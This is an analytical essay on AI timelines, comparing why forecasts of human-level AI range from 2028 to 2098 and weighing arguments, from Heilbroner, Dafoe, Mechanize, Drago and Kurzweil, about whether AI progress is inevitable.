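The philosopher Toby Ord argues that each further improvement in language models requires too much computing. His argument doesn't depend on finding anything the models can't do. On an influential early estimate, a model's prediction error is proportional to its training compute raised to the power −0.05. Halving the error therefore requires about a million times (2^20) as much compute. At the recent growth rate of four- to fivefold a year, that takes around nine years. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his work on AI and compute, Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

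There are two good replies to this argument. Small reductions in prediction error have made models much more capable, so halving the error isn't the right target. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computation needed for a given result. If they triple efficiency every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, the nine years become about five.

Money remains a constraint even if both replies are correct. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Three more years of growth at that rate would bring their annual investment to about $4 trillion, more than a tenth of the present US economy. If developers' spending levelled off, the computing they could buy would grow only as fast as chips get cheaper,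 far slower than training compute has been growing.

Shortages of chips and electricity could have the same effect sooner. The supply of chips has grown quickly so far. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) reports that revenue rose 106% in a year. Electricity may be harder to expand, because power stations and grid connections take years to build. In September Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year and chips become 49% more energy-efficient each year, the power needed triples annually. At that rate, a site that started at the size of Colossus 2 would need about 26 gigawatts by 2029. Developers can spread training over several sites, but together the sites would still need that much power.

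## Why forecasts of human-level AI differ by decades

Forecasters who have seen the same evidence on chips, benchmarks and adoption give dates for human-level AI ranging from 2028 to the end of the century. Some disagree about what will happen, but many are answering different questions.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, which combines a mathematical model with its authors' judgement. The group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from thousands of users, falls in the middle. Later dates come from an expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and from AI Impacts, which surveys researchers who publish at leading AI venues. According to Portfolio's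 *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid"), AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024.

| Forecaster | When | What has to exist | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | A target, not a forecast | March 2028 |
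| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | AI that a leading company would keep even if it meant losing all its human software engineers | Progress as fast as is technically feasible | Mid-2028 |
| Kurzweil | 1999, repeated in 2026 | A machine that passes a demanding Turing test | None | 2029 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | One system that passes a two-hour Turing test, does well on exam and coding questions, and assembles a model car | None | October 2032 |
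| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | No major disruption to science | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | No major disruption to science | 2098 |
| Superforecasters on the panel | April–May 2026 | AI that beats nine professionals in ten in every mainly non-physical occupation | It arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
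| Experts on the panel | April–May 2026 | The same | The same | 2050 |

Apart from OpenAI's target and Kurzweil's prediction, each date is a median, the point at which the forecasters give a 50% chance.

### What has to exist by the date

An automated coder needs to be good at one kind of work, but the panel's definition covers every occupation that is mainly non-physical, so a single occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay the date. In each occupation, a commercially available system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

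Metaculus users also forecast "weakly general AI", which gives some idea of how much the definition matters. That question has an easier list of tests, including school mathematics and a video game but no robot. In July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028, four years before the date for the full list.

Human-level AI may already exist if it is defined loosely enough. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) ("Researchers warn about AI's greatest risk") describes an October poll of 103 researchers, which defined AGI as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. The poll is too small to support strong conclusions about researchers in general, but people who think AGI is here may have much the same opinion of today's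 models as people who expect it in 2050.

Forecasts also differ because some predict when AI will be able to do human work and others predict when it will be widely used for that work. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives only a 50% chance that it will be doing half of those jobs within ten years after that. His forecast could fairly be reported as 2034 for capability or the mid-2040s for use.

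### If it arrives, and if nobody slows it down

The panel's 2050 is easy to misread. The median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, and 2050 is the median only if it does. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, or half of 80%. The experts also give 2065 as the date by which the conditional chance reaches 75%, which makes 60% overall. Interpolating between the two puts the ordinary median in the late 2050s. (Strictly, one shouldn't multiply the medians of separate questions, so this is approximate.)

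The panel was also forecasting its own future opinion, because AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panellists agree that it exists, and they might take years to agree. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the use of questions about what other panellists will say. A reply to the post points out that researchers often ask such questions deliberately, because people answer more honestly about others than about themselves.

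The AI Futures Project's condition works in the opposite direction, because its dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so any pause makes the real date later. In August 2026 the project admitted that it had been unclear about this. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some authors assumed there would be none.

Deliberate slowdowns would change a forecast little if companies only paused for a few weeks or adopted rules like the one Lifland modelled, which would delay human-level AI by months. But someone who expects governments to agree to a ten-year halt could accept every technical assumption behind a forecast of mid-2028 and still predict the late 2030s.

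### Before and after the automated coder

Forecasters who accept the AI Futures Project's general approach predict fairly similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo's simplest calculation starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. He estimates that uplift is now 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

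If the uplift is only 1.2, its excess over 1 has to grow from 0.2 to 19, and the date slips by just a year. That 1.2 is the top of the range METR measured in a study it thought was biased downwards. If the uplift is 2 but the excess doubles every ten months instead of five, the date slips to early 2030. Brendan Halstead, another author, puts the probability at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

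Forecasts differ by decades mostly because people expect different rates of progress after AI can automate coding. Ten doublings of algorithmic efficiency might take about five years if better AI greatly speeds up AI research, or 30 if ideas get harder to find faster than the tools improve. Nobody knows how many doublings separate an automated coder from AI that meets the panel's definition. If it were ten, two people who both expected the coder in 2028 but disagreed about the pace afterward would forecast AGI in 2033 and 2058. That 25-year gap is about the same as the gap between the forecasts from Metaculus and the panel's experts.

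For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The interviewees agreed that AI could in principle improve itself, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of the leading companies. Company staff see unreleased models and internal results, but they also have a financial interest in believing that their work is about to transform the world. Either or both could explain the difference, and the interviews can't separate them.

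### How the question is asked

The dates that survey respondents forecast depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts randomly assigns its respondents different versions of the same question, so if wording didn't matter, the answers would differ only by chance. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) presents the results for the 2023 survey.

| Subject | Question | Median answer |
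|---|---|---|
| Every task | In how many years will the chance reach 50%? | 20 years |
| Every task | What is the chance within 40 years? | 50% |
| Every occupation | In how many years will the chance reach 50%? | 70 years |
| Every occupation | What is the chance within 50 years? | 10% |

Asking for a probability instead of a year moved the 50% date for tasks from 2043 to 2063. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it by half a century. This second difference is very odd, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation too. In the 2024 survey the gap was still 56 years, and AI Impacts doesn't know why. Perhaps people think of something like translating a page when asked about tasks, and of a surgeon or a headteacher when asked about occupations.

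Adamczewski found that the press had reported the result for tasks, which gives the earlier date, far more widely than the result for occupations. When he combined the two results and used a different method of averaging, the date for a 50% chance of human-level AI in the 2023 survey moved from 2047 to 2073.

Question wording explains much of the difference between surveys, but people who answered the same question also disagreed a great deal. Asked how many years it would take for the chance of automating every task to reach 50%, the respondent at the 15th percentile said 7 and the one at the 85th said 50.

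Survey forecasts may be skewed by who responds, but it is unclear in which direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the dates too early. But Portfolio reports that only 10% of those invited to the 2024 survey responded, and that AI Impacts thinks it reached too few people at the leading companies, who now publish less. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods adds that people who had studied in Asia were less likely to respond in 2023 and expected human-level machines sooner. Underrepresenting either group would make the dates too late. AI Impacts recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

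### Two forecasts that fit together and two that don't

Kokotajlo's forecast of mid-2028 and the panel's forecast of 2050 could both be right because they refer to different milestones. In June 2028, an AI company might rather lose its software engineers than its coding agents. Code is unusually easy to check, which makes it easy to train a system to write it. The same agents might still be worse than a good negotiator or investigative journalist, or cost twenty times as much. The panel's forecast would also be right if AI took until 2050 to match people on both quality and cost in the last such occupation.

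Kokotajlo, however, thinks an automated coder would soon speed up research enough to produce AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. His date for the coder and the panel's date for AGI could both be right, but not if the coder has the effect he expects.

Different definitions can't explain the disagreement between Kurzweil and the panel if his 2029 forecast refers to a computer that does every human job better and faster than people, as he has sometimes described AGI. The panel's definition is easier to meet in almost every respect, because it leaves out physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and requires the system to beat only nine in ten professionals. Yet the median expert gives it about a 20% chance of being met by 2039 (80% of 25%). A harder goal can't be more likely than an easier one, so someone who agrees with the panel should give Kurzweil's version less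 than a 20% chance by 2039, and much less by 2029. The panel's definition is harder to meet in that it also requires a limited price and a majority vote, but the ten extra years more than make up for this.

The conditions attached to the forecasts don't reconcile them either. Kurzweil thinks nobody can stop the trend, and he and the panel could agree about the technology only if the panel's 20% mostly reflected an expectation that governments will intervene.

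### How the forecasts have done

Few forecasts of AGI have come due, so readers can check most of them only against events along the way. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors, is unusually easy to check because it describes events almost month by month. In the scenario, AI companies automate coding early in 2027 and reach superintelligence around the end of that year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, rather than a joint forecast by all the authors.

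In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that real progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as in its scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo calculates that at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. The project also acknowledged that China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as the scenario had predicted, and that the leading American companies were less secure than predicted. Its worst error was predicting that the public would become more preoccupied with AI, since the survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase. It had correctly predicted that Chinese models would be about six months behind.

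This is a good result for such a detailed scenario, though the authors graded themselves and dropped some older predictions from the latest comparison. The comparison also covers the least controversial part of the scenario. A reader could accept 80% of the pace up to autumn 2026 and still doubt that an automated coder would lead to superintelligence within a year, and there is no evidence yet on that step.

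The forecasting model behind the scenario gave December 2028 as the median date for a superhuman coder, a slightly higher bar than an automated coder. Lifland distrusted the model and put his own median in 2030, which he now thinks was closer to the truth. Armstrong, by contrast, advised trusting Kurzweil's model more than Kurzweil himself.

Forecasting panels have tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it an 8.6% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

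The 2026 panel had a similar experience before its survey closed. On 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months, METR's old long-run rate. On 8 May, METR added Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, already close to the year-end forecast. The experts' median date for eight hours was 2030. Getting from 1.5 hours to eight takes only 2.4 doublings, so that forecast implies each would take at least a year and a half.

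These errors are a reason to move the panel's date for AGI earlier, but not by any definite amount. A panel can underestimate progress on tests and still be right that AI improves less at real work than on tests. The Olympiad problems and METR's tasks also have answers that are easy to check, while the panel's definition of AGI includes many jobs that don't have such answers.

### What a changed date means

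80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds that all five groups of expert forecasters it reviews have shortened their estimates in recent years, and that none seems especially reliable. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all five groups were reacting to the same few surprising models.

Forecasters who have made full use of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would revise now. A long run of changes in one direction is therefore a sign of a mistake. The AI Impacts date for AI being able to do every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. But three changes would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. The largest change, from 2022 to 2023, followed the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts also invited authors from six publication venues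 in 2023 instead of two, so some of the change may reflect a different group of respondents rather than changed minds.

Metaculus's median forecast for the first general AI system has moved both earlier and later. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2020 the median was 2062. By the end of 2024 it was about 2031, and by July 2026 it was October 2032. Both of these later forecasts put the system a little over six years in the future, which sceptics can cite as another case of AGI staying the same distance away. The cause could also be the question's criteria, which require one system that can hold a conversation and assemble a model car. A company with a very capable language model may have no reason to build one.

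Some revisions follow a change of method. The AI Futures Project used to rely on METR's time horizons and now also extrapolates uplift and revenue. The three methods give similar dates, which Kokotajlo finds encouraging. Its forecasters admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when choosing parameters, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his. A forecaster who commented on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then checked his numbers and found he was close to Lifland. He attributed the change mostly to thinking more carefully.

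Later revisions can also make a forecast vaguer. The AI Futures Project explained that a year of slow progress might make it less confident about the date, because the remaining probability would spread over more years, and computing and staff will probably grow more slowly in those years. Moving a median from 2028 to 2032 can therefore reflect a four-year delay or much greater uncertainty about the date. A single date can't show which, so Adamczewski recommends publishing at least two points, such as the years by which the probability reaches 20% and 80%.

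### Is the disagreement philosophical?

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Georgetown University political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini argue that the prominent disputes about AI's future are mostly "subjective, philosophical disagreements over the history and future of technological change". They call the two camps "transformationalists" and "skeptics". Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil consider a transformation certain, while weak ones such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom consider it likely. Weak skeptics such as Modis also make long-range predictions, but expect growth to level off. Strong skeptics such as Acemoglu doubt that anyone can usefully predict so far ahead.

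Everyone in the debate, they argue, has to take a position on three questions that science can't settle:

1. (Possibility) Can intelligence exist outside biology, and would we recognise it?
2. (Time frame) How far ahead is it reasonable to predict?
3. (Trajectory) Do innovations come faster than the bottlenecks that hold them up, at the same rate, or more slowly?

Differences in philosophy explain some of the disagreement, but less than some have claimed. They can't explain why researchers from the same sample gave dates twenty years apart when AI Impacts changed the wording of its question. Even forecasters with the same theory of history would give different dates for an automated coder and for AI that beats most professionals at everything, because the first is an easier goal.

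The forecasters in the table all think AGI will probably arrive, so they disagree little about whether it is possible. Only 4% of the researchers in the October poll thought it could never be built. On time frame, the division is mainly between people who give dates and people who refuse to, such as Acemoglu, who limited his own analysis to ten years.

The question about trajectory matters because it is close to asking whether λ exceeds β in the equation for research feedback, and the answer can move a forecast by decades. The question is partly empirical, and better data on what companies spend and how fast their algorithms improve would narrow the range of estimates. Current estimates fall on both sides of λ = β, so forecasters rely on their general sense of how technology behaves. Fisher and Severini are right that this sense isn't technical expertise and that computer scientists have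 no special claim to it.

They also think transformationalists carry the heavier burden of argument, partly because its proponents have to show that technology will keep improving exponentially. But human-level AI doesn't require exponential improvement. An S-curve would be enough if its ceiling were above human level. Their paper includes a good example of how hard ceilings are to predict. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected the share of people online to settle at around 72%, though Modis presented the figure as notional. In the United States the share has since passed 90%. The paper also cites the historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 extrapolated the growth of technology and thought and expected it to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

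Fisher and Severini's most original argument is that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. People who are convinced that AGI is coming have a strong reason to build it before anyone else does. The AI Futures Project's dates leave out this possibility by design, because the project assumes that everyone goes as fast as they can.

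## The argument that AI progress is inevitable

The more common argument that AGI is inevitable rests on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. This argument doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, examined the two claims separately. His article renewed the debate among historians of technology, as Smith notes in *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994). Heilbroner thought that technologies must come in a roughly fixed order, because each one needs earlier knowledge and skills. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity, but James Watt still struggled to make a piston fit its cylinder in the eighteenth century, and steam power couldn't spread until a metalworking industry existed to build the engines. He also thought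 technology was fairly predictable, and that many scientists would be willing to describe its general capabilities 25 or even 50 years ahead. Kurzweil's record on twenty-year predictions doesn't support the claim that technology is this predictable.

Heilbroner was more cautious about technology's effect on society. The Soviet Union and the United States used similar machines under very different political systems. Society also influences technology, because inventors respond to rewards. Interchangeable parts failed to catch on in France and England, where governments and buyers took little interest, but they succeeded in America, where the government supported them and labour was expensive. He called his view "soft determinism", a term he borrowed from William James. He thought technology seemed to be an outside force mainly in modern market societies, which had freed invention before building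 institutions to control it. If so, technology could appear less inevitable as those institutions improve.

Heilbroner's fixed order explains why nobody could build the steam mill first, but not why a society with hand mills has to go on to steam. In 2015, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, proposed that military and economic competition compels societies to adopt new technologies. Once one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. Some historians say that a new technology only opens a door, but Dafoe replies that competition "forces us through", a point he repeated in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

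His main example is Japan, whose rulers restricted firearms and limited contact with the outside world for about two centuries. In 1853 an American commodore, Matthew Perry, arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. Within about fifteen years Japan had a new government, which set out to learn all it could from the West. Historians dispute how completely Japan had given up guns, but Perry's visit is a good example of outside pressure ending a country's freedom to decide for itself.

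Dafoe's mechanism works only if there is a rival the others can't stop, with an advantage large enough to threaten them. It can also work slowly, as Japan's two centuries show. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot in modern times, though he thinks governments still act out of fear of falling behind an adversary.

### What exactly is inevitable

People who call a technology inevitable may mean any of four things:

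1. (Arrival) Someone will build it sooner or later.
2. (Date) Someone will build it by a certain time.
3. (Order) It will come before or after certain other technologies.
4. (Form) It will have a particular design and do a particular job.

The claim that AI progress is inevitable could mean that AGI will arrive at some point, that it will arrive by 2029, that it will arrive before anyone knows how to control it, or that it will replace workers instead of assisting them. Evidence for one of these claims can count against another. Heilbroner quotes a count of 21 basically different means of flying, and argues that inventions wouldn't cluster like this if they arrived at random. The count supports the claim that flight was bound to arrive, but it also shows that flight could have taken many forms.

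Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture specifies no date or order. Bostrom thinks the order matters a great deal, so he recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. He also accepts that the conjecture would be false if people never developed some feasible technology even though research in general continued. A permanent, worldwide ban on one kind of AI would be such a case. Anyone who accepts the conjecture has already assumed that no such ban will last, so they can't use it to prove that a ban would fail.

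Barnett and colleagues go further. They think that whether technologies arrive, in what order and in what form are all roughly fixed, and that only the dates are open. But a fixed order is hard to reconcile with open dates. If people can delay one technology by ten years while work on another continues, they can change which comes first, unless one depends on the other. For example, rules that delayed autonomous AI agents but not research into controlling them would change the order.

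Dafoe uses the term "differential technological development" for changing the order in which technologies are developed. His clearest example is the seatbelt, which someone could have invented before the car. He considers the idea very important because AI safety research depends on it, but he doubts that it often works. Someone has to identify two technologies that are both within reach, predict the long-run consequences of each, and influence which comes first. Identifying technologies within reach is hard, and investors already put a lot of effort into it, but predicting the consequences is even harder.

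### Mechanize's argument

Barnett and colleagues argue for inevitability in four steps:

1. (Simultaneity) Independent inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, so inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist.
2. (Convergence) Societies without contact develop similar technologies, so there is often only one efficient solution to a problem.
3. (Advantage) People can resist a technology that has good substitutes, but not one that gives its users quick, overwhelming and unique advantages.
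4. (Automation) AI that fully replaces workers gives such advantages, so someone will build it.

The most detailed reply is *Technocalvinism* by Luke Drago, who co-founded the AI start-up Workshop Labs. The title compares Mechanize's founders to John Calvin, who taught that God decides in advance who will be saved. Drago accepts that each technology depends on earlier ones, but thinks people at a given stage can choose what to build next.

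### Inventors who arrive together

Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for very similar telephones on the same day in 1876. *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 such cases. The sociologist Robert Merton later studied 264. Barnett and colleagues quote his conclusion that it is normal in science for several people to make the same discovery independently, and that discoveries made only once need special explanation.

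A list of multiple discoveries can't on its own show that discoveries are inevitable, because it leaves out those that only one person made and those that people could have made but didn't. Merton replied that many single discoveries would have been multiple if other researchers hadn't dropped their work when they heard someone had beaten them. This surely happens, but if every single discovery counts as a multiple discovery that was interrupted, no evidence could count against his view.

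Simple probability shows how much the missing cases matter. Merton's list included 179 discoveries with two discoverers and 51 with three. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested that the number of discoverers might follow a Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent chance events coincide. If each possible discovery has one discoverer on average in a given period, the share with each number of discoverers is as follows.

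| Number of discoverers | Share of possible discoveries |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One | 37% |
| Two | 18% |
| Three or more | 8% |

In this model, pairs are three times as common as trios, not far from Merton's ratio of 3.5. So his long list is compatible with a world where most discoveries have a single discoverer and more than a third of possible discoveries are never made.

A determinist can reply that the missed discoveries can still be made. If the search continues at the same rate for five such periods, fewer than 1% will remain. This is a good argument that nearly all of them will eventually be made, but if each period lasts ten years, chance alone can move the date of a discovery by decades.

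The average also depends on how many people are looking. With thousands of researchers at rival companies working on AI, the average for any promising idea is probably well above one, so one company quitting would change little. If everyone stopped looking, the average would be zero. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. But because everyone on these lists was trying, it is no evidence that a technology will arrive if they all stop.

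Barnett and colleagues also point out that the computing needed to train GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and that OpenAI trained the model just two years later. Dafoe similarly thinks breakthroughs in AI have a natural window. Before it opens, computing costs too much for an idea to be useful, and by the time it closes, computing is so cheap that any PhD student could stumble on the idea.

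The window is quite wide, though, because the supply of computing depends on how much people choose to spend. At its recent growth rate, the computing used for training increases a hundredfold in about three years. With fixed budgets and only cheaper chips to rely on, the same increase would take more than eleven. Drago credits the rapid progress to particular decisions, such as Google's publication of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and wealthy donors' support for OpenAI when it was a nonprofit. He thinks these and other choices brought general intelligence decades closer. That is hard to establish, but even an eight-year difference would make most forecasts of a date wrong.

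### Wheels without carts

Barnett and colleagues' main example of convergence is the similarity between Spanish and Aztec societies when they met in 1519. Their ancestors had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both societies had irrigation, currency, street grids, tax officials and standing armies.

Drago replies that people in Mesoamerica knew about the wheel and put it on children's toys, but never used it for transport. The Maya built raised roads, one more than sixty miles long, but had no carts. The usual explanation is that the region had no animals that could pull carts. Drago points out that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs.

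Mechanize could answer that carts were worth much less without oxen or horses, so even this exception fits a theory based on incentives. It also claims only that societies develop "roughly" the same technologies, but that wording allows for large differences. People in the Near East were smelting iron by about 1200 BC, and nobody in the Americas was doing so when Columbus arrived some 2,700 years later. A determinist can say that people in the Americas would have smelted iron eventually, but would then have to drop any claim about when.

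The Spanish conquest supports Dafoe's mechanism better than it supports convergence. The Aztecs could do without carts, steel and ocean-going ships until they met people who had them. AI developers read one another's papers and hire one another's staff, so competition should affect them much sooner than it affected isolated societies. This difference strengthens Mechanize's case about AI, but it makes the Aztecs a poor example of how technologies spread today.

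### Advantages nobody can refuse

Barnett and colleagues need the advantage premise to explain why people have held back from human cloning and why the United States nearly stopped developing nuclear power. They argue that other fuels can replace nuclear power, and that cloning would take many decades to give anyone a competitive edge. Drago calls this argument unfalsifiable, because one can always say afterwards that a neglected technology can't have offered a decisive advantage.

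He is only half right, because one can judge whether a technology has substitutes and how soon it brings benefits without knowing whether people adopted it. But Barnett and colleagues don't say how large an advantage must be, or how soon it must come, for nobody to be able to resist it, so a critic can't tell which cases would refute their claim.

People can also create substitutes. Drago's example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with fossil fuels on cost. Mechanize could answer that people first burned coal and oil on a vast scale, and switched only as the alternatives became cheap. Dafoe would have some sympathy with that answer, since he suspects people often exaggerate how much early investment could have changed the course of technology. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, described a moderate position, that with foresight people might have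 had practical electric cars five or ten years sooner.

How hard it would be to refuse AI depends on how much it raises economic growth. Suppose two countries start equally rich, and one forgoes advanced AI and keeps growing at 2% per person a year. If AI raises the other's growth to 4.5%, in the range that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline, it will be 27% richer after ten years. If AI raises growth to 12%, in the range that Amodei has suggested, it will be two and a half times as rich. Neighbouring countries often live with a gap of 27%, but few governments would accept a gap as large as the second, because the richer country could buy much more military power. People who expect AI's economic effects to be slow have less reason to think that no country can refuse it.

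Everyone capable of building the technology would also have to refuse. If ten developers each had an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would hold back is only 35%, and with a hundred developers it is close to zero. An agreement with inspections could improve these odds a lot, because the developers would no longer be deciding independently.

The automation premise is that AI will replace workers rather than assist them. Barnett and colleagues compare giving a cleaner better tools with building a robot that cleans by itself. Because a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without any workers, Barnett and colleagues expect robots to replace cleaners, and they think the same applies to virtually every job. Drago answers that AI tools have more potential customers than full automation does, so their makers can learn and improve faster. He also wanted toolmakers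 to exploit the weaknesses of AI agents, but he was writing in 2025, when agents were much less capable than they are now.

### Kurzweil's answer to Bill Joy

Kurzweil's best-known defence of inevitability concerns the harm that stopping would do. In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired*. Joy, who had first been alarmed by a conversation with Kurzweil, feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would let small groups do enormous damage, because their products might copy themselves and the makers wouldn't need rare materials or large factories. He called for "relinquishment", which meant giving up development of the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of the knowledge behind them.

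Kurzweil gave three main replies, which he set out in essays and in *The Singularity Is Near*:

1. (Benefits) The same research would cure diseases and relieve poverty, so giving it up would cost many lives.
2. (Enforcement) Progress comes from thousands of small and useful steps in many fields, and only a worldwide totalitarian government could stop them all.
3. (Displacement) A ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it and those building defences would fall behind.

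Kurzweil did support giving up a few narrow technologies, such as machines that can reproduce by themselves in the wild, and he wanted much more spending on defences.

The point about benefits is a reason not to stop, but it doesn't show whether anyone could. The other two points are relevant to that question, but they mostly suggest that stopping would be terrible or would work badly. Kurzweil also supports narrow bans and faster work on defences, so he thinks people can influence the order and form of technology, whatever he says about the overall trend.

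Enforcing a ban looks easier for advanced AI than for the technologies Joy feared, at least for now. Training a leading model takes enormous data centres filled with chips from a handful of manufacturers, and inspectors could find those data centres. But training a model of any given capability keeps getting cheaper. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and chips give 49% more performance per dollar each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $11 million in three years. A ban on research would slow that fall but wouldn't erase existing knowledge. Kurzweil's objection therefore gets stronger the longer a ban has to last.

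### Forecasts that help themselves come true

Merton also coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His example was a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie applied the idea to technology and argued that steady trends last partly because engineers and managers expect them to.

Moore's law is his most familiar example. A chipmaker that expects its rivals to double their transistor counts in two years has to plan to do the same. Equipment suppliers time their new machines to match, and software companies write programs for chips that don't exist yet. In the 1990s the industry began publishing roadmaps of the problems it had to solve and by when. This helps explain why companies kept increasing their research effort instead of letting progress slow.

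Expecting a trend to continue can attract a lot of money for research, but the research can still fail. Chipmakers expected processors' clock speeds to keep rising, for example, but the speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s because the chips were getting too hot.

Something similar may be happening in AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev) describes a study of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. The study argued that such visions lock countries in, because they need returns on their investments and have to fulfill their promises. The documents alone can't establish this, since governments may call AI inevitable because they can see companies building it. On a smaller scale, *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* (danah boyd, 2024) describes research on NASA teams, which project their current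 work into the future as if the path were settled. This helps them work together despite uncertain funding.

If belief drives AI progress, whether that progress is inevitable depends on who is choosing. A company that expects its rivals to continue can't prevent AGI by stopping alone. All the companies together could prevent it, at least for a while, if each came to expect the others to hold back. AI progress would then be inevitable only if their expectations can't realistically change in this way. Belief in a forecast can also keep it from coming true, because if enough people expect dangerous AI, they may demand rules that prevent it.

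### Who gains from the word "inevitable"

In 2019 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told the *New York Times* that "Technology happens because it is possible", paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer. The journalist Garrison Lovely replies in his newsletter *Obsolete* that technology results from deliberate human choices.

Critics often suspect that claims of inevitability serve the people who make them. According to boyd, venture capitalists and the National Science Foundation both want to hear confident predictions in sales pitches. Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting readers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. Drago thinks they call automation inevitable because they need scarce engineers to help them achieve it. Such claims also help anyone who wants to avoid consulting the public. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars have long recognised an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism,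 since there is little point in voting on something if nobody can refuse it.

The other side has interests too. Drago's own company is developing AI models that work on behalf of individual people, which is one of the alternatives he recommends. boyd adds that tech critics also fall into deterministic thinking, because dire predictions appeal to funders and make good opinion pieces.

A speaker's motive matters most when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something. If the head of an AI company says that unreleased models make AGI certain within two years, outsiders can't check the claim, and the company's need for investors is a good reason to discount it. Mechanize's argument, by contrast, relies on public facts about telephones, Aztecs and nuclear weapons, and how well those facts support its conclusion doesn't depend on who wrote the essay.

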